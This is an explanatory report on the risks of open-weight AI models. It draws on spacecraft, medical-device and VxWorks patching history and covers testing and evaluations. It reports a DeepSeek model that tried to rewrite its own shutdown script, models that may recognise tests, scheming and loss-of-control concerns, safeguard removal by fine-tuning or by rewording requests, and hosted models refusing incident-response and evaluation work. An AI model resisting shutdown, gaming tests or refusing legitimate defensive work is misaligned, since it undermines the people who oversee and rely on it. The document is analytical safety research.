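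For some other implants and wearable devices, manufacturers had no update to offer. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, reviews 18 FDA warnings issued between 2013 and 2025. When Abbott extended its fix to implanted defibrillators in 2018, some devices could not accept it, so doctors could switch off their radio link instead. Doing so blocked attacks over that link but also ended remote monitoring through it. In 2019 the FDA announced a recall of 11 Medtronic insulin pump models because no update could remove the risk. It told patients to keep their pumps within their control while they waited for replacements. Replacement was realistic because a pump worn outside the body is far easier to swap than a pacemaker.

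### One flaw in many makers' products

Manufacturers rarely write all of a device's software. Many industrial controllers, hospital monitors and printers run VxWorks, an operating system from Wind River. In July 2019 the security firm Armis (2019) announced 11 flaws in the part of VxWorks that handles network traffic. It called them URGENT/11 and estimated that they exposed more than 200 million devices. Six were critical, and some let an attacker take over a device remotely.

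Wind River had updated versions ready when Armis made the announcement, but it could not send them straight to the affected devices. Each manufacturer had to identify which of its products contained the faulty code, build the correction into its own firmware and test it. The owner then had to install the new firmware, which in a factory may mean stopping a production line. Menon notes that some medical devices also contained a version of the network code that its original supplier no longer supported. Developers who build on an open-weight model can inherit its flaws in a similar way.

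About 17 months after the announcement, Armis' *Unpatched, Unprepared, Unprotected* (2020) reported that 97% of the affected industrial devices were still unpatched. Among affected devices, 2.38% of those made by Rockwell Automation and under 1% of those made by Schneider Electric had the fix, according to Vumetric's *Vast Majority of OT Devices Affected by Urgent/11 Vulnerabilities Still Unpatched* (2020). These figures all come from Armis, which sells security for such equipment and so benefits from alarm about it. But even if the true share of patched devices were several times higher, most would still have had the flaws.

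If owners kept patching 3% of the remaining flawed devices every 17 months, it would take about 23 such periods, or more than 30 years, to patch half of them (0.97²³ ≈ 0.5). At this pace, most of the flawed devices would wear out or become obsolete long before anyone patched them.

### When every copy fails for the same reason

Identical backups can share a weakness, as the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter showed. Products sold in large numbers can too, which changes how to interpret a low failure rate.

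If a manufacturer sells a million devices, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in a given year, it can expect about 1,000 failures that year. If the devices break independently, the standard deviation, a measure of how far the total typically falls from the average, is √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. The total will nearly always be between 900 and 1,100, so the manufacturer can stock spare parts and hire repair staff to match.

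Now suppose the devices never break independently, but each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone discovers a flaw they all share. The average is still 1,000 affected devices a year, but the number will be zero in almost every year and a million in a year when a flaw is found. The standard deviation rises to about 31,600. Enough capacity to repair 1,000 devices a year would be far too little when a million needed repair at once.

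Engineers use the term common-cause failure when a single shared flaw makes many units fail. Testing more units does little to reveal a flaw in the design, because a thousand identical consoles put through the same test will give essentially the same result. An attacker who finds the flaw once can use it against every console that shares the design.

Variety in software versions gives some protection. CERT NZ's *'Urgent 11' vulnerabilities in VxWorks operating systems*, an advisory from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, lists several versions that did not have the flaws, including some older ones and those meant for safety certification. But each extra version needs its own testing and maintenance, while a manufacturer with one standard design can write a single correction that works on every copy.

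### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets security rules for most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks. Medical devices have separate rules. Most of the Act's requirements will apply from December 11, 2027.

Manufacturers will have to assess a product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable flaws. They must also make sure security updates can fix flaws found later. Where applicable, these updates should install automatically by default, although users can opt out.

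The manufacturer must support the product for as long as people can reasonably be expected to use it, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Security updates must generally be free, and each must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later. Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year support will end.

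Other provisions deal with the delays that URGENT/11 exposed. Manufacturers must keep a list of the main software components in each product, so they can tell whether a newly discovered flaw affects that product. A manufacturer that writes a fix for someone else's component must share it with whoever maintains that component.

The reporting rules have applied since September 11, 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how they can protect themselves.

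The Act does not expressly ban permanent start-up code. It requires products to be updatable only where relevant and based on the assessed risks, which probably leaves room for a read-only root of trust. If such code proves faulty during the support period and the product no longer meets the Act's requirements, the manufacturer must make the product compliant, withdraw it from sale or recall it, as appropriate.

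Products sold before December 11, 2027 are exempt from most of these rules unless someone substantially modifies them after that date, but the reporting duties still apply. The Act can therefore require the manufacturer of an older device with a permanent flaw to warn its owner without requiring a repair or replacement.

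## Where does the comparison with spacecraft and devices fail?

NASA cannot repair a lander on Mars because it is too far away, but the distance also protects the lander from tampering. Nintendo cannot fix a console's faulty start-up code because it is in read-only memory, which also stops attackers from changing it. An open-weight model is different because its weights are easy to rewrite. The developer cannot repair every copy because the copies belong to other people, who decide what happens to them.

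### Users can rewrite the weights

Operators lock a spacecraft's memory against stray commands, and a phone rejects software that lacks a valid signature. Published weights have no such protection. A developer can sign the original file so that users can check that their copy is authentic, but the programs that run models will also run an altered, unsigned copy.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples undid its safety training for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened safety training, though less, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may damage the safeguards without meaning to. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could at least screen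 the examples customers submitted or stop offering fine-tuning, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do either.

Removing safeguards has since become routine. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that this once took a senior specialist at a leading laboratory, but that anyone can now do it on a $400 laptop, sometimes in a few minutes. Alice sells safety testing, so it stands to gain from concern about the problem. However, *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* (Curry, 2026) reports that Alice, working with the Financial Times, removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 in minutes.

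Nobody has an exact count of such models. Casper, in the December 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number on Hugging Face at about 7,000, based on a search for two common labels. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, but this figure is based on a different set of labels, so the two figures do not show that the number is falling.

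10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a more detailed count. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published at least 3,471 original models with their safeguards deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies. About 89 originals appeared each month until late 2025, when someone released a tool that automated the removal. About 338 appeared each month over the next four and a half months. The totals count listings, which an AI model sorted, and some listings may contain the same weights.

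Modification can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and leave most of its ability intact. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of modification. Every model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of ability in at least one case. In those cases, all 21 scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes them as 21 of the most popular models, but the comparison covered small models, with up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of a single Llama model that researchers had tried to harden against modification.

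### Owners can remove a safe mode

When a spacecraft detects a serious fault, it enters a safe mode that the fault should not be able to disable. The closest equivalent in a language model is its trained refusal of requests that look dangerous. But the person who triggers the refusal may also own that copy of the model, and can then remove the refusal by fine-tuning. A separate shutdown program doesn't solve this, since the owner can run the model without it.

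Adding more safeguards of the same kind may not help much. On iPhones with faulty start-up code, a separate security processor limited the damage, but a downloaded model has no second processor that its developer controls. Safeguards trained into the same weights can fail together, like the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter's identical file systems. A single round of fine-tuning may weaken all of these safeguards, and researchers are trying to make ones that withstand it.

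### An opponent looks for the weak point

Radiation hits a spacecraft's chips regardless of which ones are weakest. Engineers can measure how much radiation to expect, and a low failure rate in tests gives some reason to expect a low rate in flight.

A failure rate is less informative when an intelligent opponent is looking for the failures. Suppose one in ten million possible requests gets past a model's safeguards. If people sent a million requests at random, the chance that any would succeed is about 10% (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). But an attacker, instead of choosing at random, can reword a request after each refusal. Once they find a version that works, they can use it every time and tell others. With the weights on their own machine, they can also search for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

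Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that defenders have to guard every route because an attacker needs only one. Zhang's main criticism is that developers often test for misuse without stating which attackers they have in mind. The meaning of a finding that a model gives little help with a weapon depends on whether the evaluators imagined an amateur with a free week or a state laboratory with several years. Zhang proposes that developers specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

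In structural engineering, a factor of safety of 1.4 means nothing until engineers specify the limit load it multiplies. A claim that a model is safe similarly depends on which attacks it was tested against. But an opponent, unlike a load, can respond to the design. If a developer publishes a list of the attacks its model withstood, a capable opponent will try something else.

A release can also make other companies' products less secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. They can experiment on the open model in private, then try what they have learned on the closed model, whose provider might have caught them if they had done the whole search there.

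### One person's modification serves everyone

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the modified model, and others can then use it without repeating the work. An owner who breaks into a console can publish instructions, but every other owner still has to apply them to their own console.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of actor. Ordinary users do not change weights and rely on tools published by others. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build larger systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. Publishing the weights gives all four groups access, whereas a provider that hosts the model can try to exclude some of them.

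The weakest actors gain most from this arrangement because others do the difficult work. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the modified model, an ordinary user can download it and get the same behaviour. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the interaction between the levels more important than any single level.

The number of downloads matters too, because a popular model is likely to reach someone who will remove its safeguards and publish the result, even if nearly all users are honest. Suppose each person who downloads a model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this. After 1,000 downloads, the chance that at least one person has done so is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%. After 100,000 downloads, it is over 99.99%.

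10a Labs found a division of labour of this kind. At least 1,055 accounts on Hugging Face had produced models without safeguards, and at least 1,011 had repackaged them, usually in compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the producers also repackaged models. Other people then built applications on these models, including 110 that mention the messaging service Telegram, where users can type to a chatbot. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve harmful or legitimate purposes.

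Repackaged copies also stay up when the original disappears, but hosting sites still have some control. Three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies, and one of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. However, Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many comparable ones stayed up.

Easy-to-use tools are starting to blur the distinctions between the four levels. Tse and colleagues assign the removal of safeguards to professional teams and well-resourced actors, but an ordinary user can now remove them from small models. Hardware still limits who can remove them from the largest models.

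### The harm falls on people outside the project

When NASA lost Mars Observer, the loss fell mainly on NASA and the scientists who had hoped for its data. A patient with a pacemaker bears the risk of a flaw but also gets the benefit, and can discuss both with a doctor. If someone uses an open image model to make a fake sexual picture of a colleague, the colleague gets no benefit and has no say.

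AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) suggests who these outsiders are. The organisation studied widely used image applications on Hugging Face and set up some of its own. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Of such requests, 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor.

These applications run on Hugging Face's service, where someone could in principle see and block the requests. Private copies leave no record there. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse imagery, which has found that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline with little chance of being detected.

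Outsiders bear much of the harm, so a developer's own tolerance for risk cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. The closest precedent in spaceflight is the limit on expected casualties from a rocket launch. Analysts can estimate those casualties because they know roughly how often rockets fail and where the pieces land. Nobody has comparable statistics on how often people will misuse a model, so a developer could adopt a similar limit but would find it harder to calculate whether a model meets it.

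### Defenders get the same model

A cracked bracket is of no use to anyone, but a model's ability to find security flaws can help a criminal break into a hospital's network or help the hospital's staff fix the flaws first. The model is working correctly in both cases.

Safeguards can hinder defenders, as they did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the company asked commercial hosted models to analyse material from the attack, and they refused. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers. The refusals came when delay could have done harm, but the paper cautions that one incident cannot show how often such refusals happen, how quickly a provider could have overridden them, or how much GLM 5.2 contributed to the response.

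Models with their safeguards removed also have legitimate uses. Michigan Public's report mentions cybersecurity research, catching criminals, and law enforcement simulations of possible terrorist attacks.

Supporters of open release often compare it to open-source software, where many people can find and correct mistakes. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma accept part of this comparison in *Open-Access AI* (2024). Outsiders can attack an open-weight model, report what they find, and improve the safeguards of other models too. But they usually lack the training data and code, so they cannot trace a flaw to its source or rebuild the model without it. If a model overuses the word "delve", for example, they can guess that its training data contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but they cannot check. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source software can often send the project a correction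 that benefits everyone, but Nobel and colleagues argue that open-weight models have no real equivalent.

Tse and colleagues think open release lowers the overall risk only if defences spread faster than dangerous abilities improve and reach attackers. The slow patching of the URGENT/11 flaws is a reason to doubt that defences will spread that fast on their own. Zhang cites an early survey of experts that also suggests attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

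### Projects that allow only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, draws a much more pessimistic lesson from spacecraft. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that a project with only one try stays dangerous even if its designers build in a means of repair. His argument concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, rather than open release as such. A company that kept its weights secret would face the same problem, because a superintelligence that turned against people could stop them from correcting it.

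Yudkowsky notes that Viking 1's operators could send it new software until an update cut the link they needed to send more. He compares a repair channel to an aircraft's wings, which hold it up but do not make it weightless. He says NASA had experience from earlier probes, ground tests and an excellent grasp of the physics for Mars Observer, but eleven months in space differed from any of the tests. He also cites the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built before the Second World War. French commanders could lose a skirmish and learn from it, but after the country fell in 1940 they could not go back and build the line differently. A project can therefore include many recoverable mistakes and still allow only one try overall.

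Yudkowsky goes on to argue that ASI researchers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and must then apply what they learn to one strong enough to do so. He likens this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. He concludes that nobody should try to build ASI with anything like current methods.

In the discussion that followed, those with the strongest replies accepted that some failures would be final but disputed how much people can learn beforehand. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks argued that each new level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, but that preparation with weaker AIs can reduce that chance substantially. The reduction depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks considers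 the disagreement quantitative and thinks historical examples of failure cannot settle it.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls a try "first" to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. Realistic tests can make a try less of a first, while monitoring and extra layers of protection can make it less critical. Kokotajlo still largely agrees with Yudkowsky, partly because he expects several such tries. If each of two independent tries had a one in three chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%. He also notes that an AI, unlike a rocket, might recognize a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

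Another commenter asked whether "one-shot" means anything more than that extinction is permanent. With enough warning of an approaching asteroid, people could send a second mission if the first failed to deflect it. Others answered that a try is critical if the attempt itself can prevent another, as launching a hostile superintelligence would and a failed asteroid mission usually would not. Having only one try does not guarantee failure. A further commenter observed that Germany had only one try at getting around the Maginot Line and succeeded.

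A former aerospace engineer offered cubesats, which are very small and cheap satellites, as some evidence of how much engineers learn from earlier failures. Until about 2009, roughly half of all cubesats never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days. The share later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design, and to ready-made parts that had already flown on other missions.

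Open-weight developers resemble those cubesat builders more than Yudkowsky's superintelligence project. They release one model after another, most failures so far have been survivable, and a new model often resembles the last. But cubesat builders can tell when a satellite stops transmitting, while developers never see some of the misuse of their models and so can't learn from it.

### Misuse or loss of control?

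People worry about two dangers from advanced AI. In misuse, a person directs a model to do harm. In loss of control, an AI system pursues something its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it.

Open release clearly makes misuse easier, but evidence of the resulting harm is uneven. It is strongest for sexual images and largely anecdotal for violence. For example, Michigan Public reported a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used a model without safeguards to research explosives for an attack.

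Tse and colleagues found "no substantial evidence" that loss of control is a greater danger with open release than with closed release, so they left it out of their list of the risks that openness increases. They still consider loss of control a serious danger and say they will add it to the list if evidence appears.

The July break-in fits their position. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that OpenAI's investigation identified an internal research model as the main cause, so this was a closed model held by its own developer. Many researchers expect the most capable models to keep appearing first inside a few companies. On this view, those companies should meet the problem first and could use well-controlled models to defend against others.

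Some AI safety writers reply that this leaves the world with no plan for loss of control in open models. Most research on controlling AI assumes that the operator wants to keep control and will take basic precautions. Once millions of people can run a capable model, some will not take these precautions, and a few may remove them on purpose. In 2023, an anonymous developer gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. It achieved nothing, but it is evidence that someone will try this. Because it ran on a hosted OpenAI model, it doesn't show that open weights are necessary to try.

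These writers also doubt that companies would announce a loss of control promptly, or that governments could agree on a response before open models caught up. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

The July incident also gives their argument some support, because OpenAI was running the internal model with reduced safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model can reduce its safeguards further, with no security team watching. Tse and colleagues are right that nobody has documented a serious loss of control that open release caused or worsened. But developers cannot monitor open-weight models that other people run, so such evidence would be hard to collect. For current releases, misuse is the better-supported concern. Loss of control becomes more pressing as open models get better at working for long periods without supervision.

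### Which engineering methods carry over?

| Engineering method | Does it carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for one fault that disables every backup | Yes | Many products may depend on the same model |
| Testing a proven part again for a new use | Yes | A model that was safe in one setting may not be safe in another |
| Listing components and warning users of flaws | Yes | Makers of derivatives need to know which model they built on |
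| Factors of safety and margins | In altered form | Nobody can measure the "load" an opponent will apply, and a model's abilities may grow after release |
| Testing a craft as it will fly | In altered form | Developers also have to test what users could turn the model into |
| Spares and layers of protection | In altered form | Safeguards in the same weights can fail together, so some protection must come from outside the model |
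| Digital signatures | In altered form | They identify an original copy but do not stop an altered one from running |
| Limits on harm to the public | In altered form | The principle applies, but no reliable failure rates exist for deliberate misuse |
| Safe modes and watchdog timers | No | The owner of a copy can remove them |
| Repair or shutdown by remote command | No | The developer can offer a new version but cannot impose it |

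## Can testing before release show that a model is safe enough?

Engineers test a spacecraft in the state in which it will fly. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fully do the same, because after release the model will exist in thousands of versions, most of them made by other people. The developer can test the version it plans to publish, and can also try to build and test the most dangerous version that someone else might make.

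### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer sends a model n dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p, and each request is an independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

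n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 1,000 uses. A model that failed that often would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20. If people sent it a million similar requests a day, it would give about 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

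Testing would take too long to show that failure rates are much lower. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a machine runs continuously for T hours without failure, the upper bound on its hourly failure rate is 3/T, so showing a rate below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand computers running in parallel would still need 340 years.

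Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the alternative of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that would also take an impractical amount of testing.

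Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Under their assumptions, someone who knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing should put the chance of another t hours without failure at about T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, but the chance of another billion is only about one in a million. Knowing how engineers designed the program can justify more confidence, but that extra confidence does not come from the tests.

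Developers can test a language model much faster than an aircraft computer, because they can run many copies at once. A million trials without a failure would lower the bound to 3 in a million. But the trials have to be independent, and 3,000 requests made by rewording 30 questions may be little better than 30 trials, for which the bound is about 10%. The test requests also have to resemble the ones users will send.

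### Where the bound stops applying

An opponent who rewords a request until the model complies is deliberately looking for cases the test missed. Adding more test requests helps only a little, because there are too many possible requests to cover. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens, the word fragments a model reads, than particles in the known universe.

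Fine-tuning undermines the argument more thoroughly, because it produces new weights and the failure-free test results apply only to the old ones. For the modified model, n is zero, so the rule of three gives no bound. Goddard's engineers qualify a part again when its use changes, but the developer of an open-weight model would have to test versions that other people have not made yet.

Che and colleagues measured how misleading tests of an unmodified model can be. They applied eight methods of "unlearning" to a small Llama 3 model. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model's weights, in this case knowledge of hazardous biology. They measured what remained with a four-option multiple-choice test, on which guessing scores about 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored 70%.

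The method that best removed the knowledge while preserving the model's other abilities brought the score down to 26%. The researchers then tried five prompting techniques to recover the knowledge, and the best raised the score to only 28%. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but altering the model itself raised the score to 66%. For seven of the eight removal methods, the most effective alteration brought the score to at least 57%. For the eighth, the score reached only 36%, but the model often had trouble writing fluently.

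These experiments used a model with 8 billion weights that newer models have long since surpassed, so the exact scores are out of date, but the lesson for testing doesn't depend on them. Prompting reveals only the abilities a tester manages to draw out, so it gives a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Testing what an attacker could build

In worst-case testing, the developer acts as an attacker would, removing the model's safeguards and training it to be better at dangerous tasks, and then measures what the model can do. Che and colleagues take the idea from safety engineering, where engineers test critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect in use. NASA, for example, loads structures to 1.4 times their limit load.

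This tests what the model could do if it never refused, rather than how often it refuses. An attacker can easily remove refusals, but usually has to work harder to add knowledge or skills the model lacks. Evidence that a model cannot do something is therefore more likely to remain valid after release than evidence that it will refuse.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI published software that makes part of this comparison routine (*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, 2025). They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate dangerous capability by multiplying the share of technical questions the model answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with.

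Suppose a small model answers 55% of the technical questions correctly and a large one answers 85%. If both comply with 5% of dangerous requests, they score 0.03 and 0.04, so they look about equally safe. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% in both, the scores rise to 0.52 and 0.81. The gap between the scores with and without safeguards is then about 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one, and the large model's greater knowledge accounts for all of the difference.

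Dombrowski and colleagues found roughly this pattern in two families of models from 2024, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights. With safeguards, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 on biology whatever their size, but once the safeguards were removed, scores rose with size. A developer that tested only the version it planned to publish would have seen almost no sign of the growing danger. Removing the safeguards barely changed how many technical questions the models answered correctly, so the safety training had made the models withhold knowledge but had not removed it.

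The method of removal can also affect the test results. Fine-tuning made the models' answers to harmless questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points. A method that edits the weights directly, without training, caused almost no such damage. A tester who used only crude fine-tuning could therefore mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

The score is a rough proxy for risk because the technical questions are harmless, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. In that case, the score would make the risk look greater than it is. Dombrowski and colleagues also caution that two families are too few to establish a general rule.

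A model with no safeguards has no safety gap, so a small gap does not necessarily mean that a model is safe. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit organisation, of Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a hosted model from Anthropic, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test on it. The refusals guarded against misuse of the hosted model but also kept SaferAI from measuring its ability, which is what evaluators most need to know about a published model.

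### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They concentrated on the larger of the two gpt-oss models and imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

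The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it for biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and separately for cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. They used the same training methods OpenAI uses for its products. OpenAI did not release the modified weights, and the paper describes the procedure only in general terms.

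The biology results show that refusals can hide much of what a model can do. On one set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the published version of gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored higher than human experts, who got roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

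To interpret these scores, the team compared the modified model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of biological risk. A model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run four further tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average.

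The extra training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity skills. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the gain could have been due to chance, and it remained behind o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The models failed mostly because they managed their time badly, misused their tools and gave up too early on promising approaches, rather than because they lacked hacking knowledge.

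Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the existing open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, though often by a small margin. On most tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. The team concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

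The comparison was uneven because the team did not fine-tune the other open models, and the team acknowledges that it therefore underestimated how dangerous they could become. This probably made gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it was, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the added risk was small. However, the tests did not establish the worst case for the models already in circulation.

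Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the decision on other grounds, objecting that OpenAI compared its model with a baseline that shifts over time, relied on its own internal framework and had no external oversight. SecureBio's tests partly answer the objection about oversight, since outsiders did examine the model, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant and whether to publish. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter.

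The findings about gpt-oss are now out of date, especially in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, matched a leading hosted model from February. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, using fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. A developer that publishes a model today therefore has to repeat the test in simulated networks rather than rely on the failures of 2025 models.

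### How developers tested their 2026 releases

Tests like OpenAI's did not immediately become normal practice. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Researchers had no standard procedure for such tests, and existing toolkits covered only some of the ways to alter a model. Casper and colleagues worry that developers could exploit these gaps by adding superficial safeguards that do well against whichever attacks the testers choose.

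Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a later case. Before the American company published its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, its own staff tested them for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, for misuse more generally, and for how they responded to harmful requests in text, images and sound across 17 languages. The last set of tests paired each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one, which would show whether a model refused everything that looked suspicious.

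Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

| Organisation | What it tested |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse and violations of the company's rules for the model |
| Handshake AI | Conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and recognising tests |

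Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, because it did not consider refusals a lasting safeguard. These versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It noted that neither model was among the most capable available and that its approach would have to change as its models improved.

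Thinking Machines' assessment was broader than OpenAI's in that four outside organisations took part, one of which looked for signs of loss of control. But it seems to have been narrower in how the model was trained for testing. OpenAI removed its model's refusals and then trained it to be better at dangerous tasks, while Thinking Machines describes only training Inkling to comply with requests. The company also gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close Inkling came to the models it was compared with, or how far short of a dangerous level it fell.

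Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and their testing has been harder to assess. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that the technical document for DeepSeek's V3.2, a model since superseded, did not mention any safety tests before release. DeepSeek might have run tests without publishing the results, but outsiders had no way to know.

In November 2026, Concordia AI evaluated a DeepSeek model with and without the filters that run on the provider's computers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. The article does not report how many tests Concordia AI ran or what the model had been asked to do, and the percentages mean little without both. Concordia AI also works on safety standards with Z.AI, a DeepSeek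 competitor.

Comparing results with and without the provider's filters is useful whatever the exact figures. A downloaded copy of the model comes without those filters, so only the result without them is relevant to a decision about publishing the weights.

DeepSeek adopted a policy on December 3 under which approval for hosted use no longer implies approval for open release, according to ChinaTechNews. Before publishing any weights, the company will remove the external filters and test the model again for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control. It will also keep the staff who evaluate a model separate from those who manage its release. This improves on publishing without reported tests. But the tested model will still have the refusals trained into its weights, and an attacker could remove those too. As ChinaTechNews describes it, the policy does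 not commit DeepSeek to testing the model after hostile fine-tuning.

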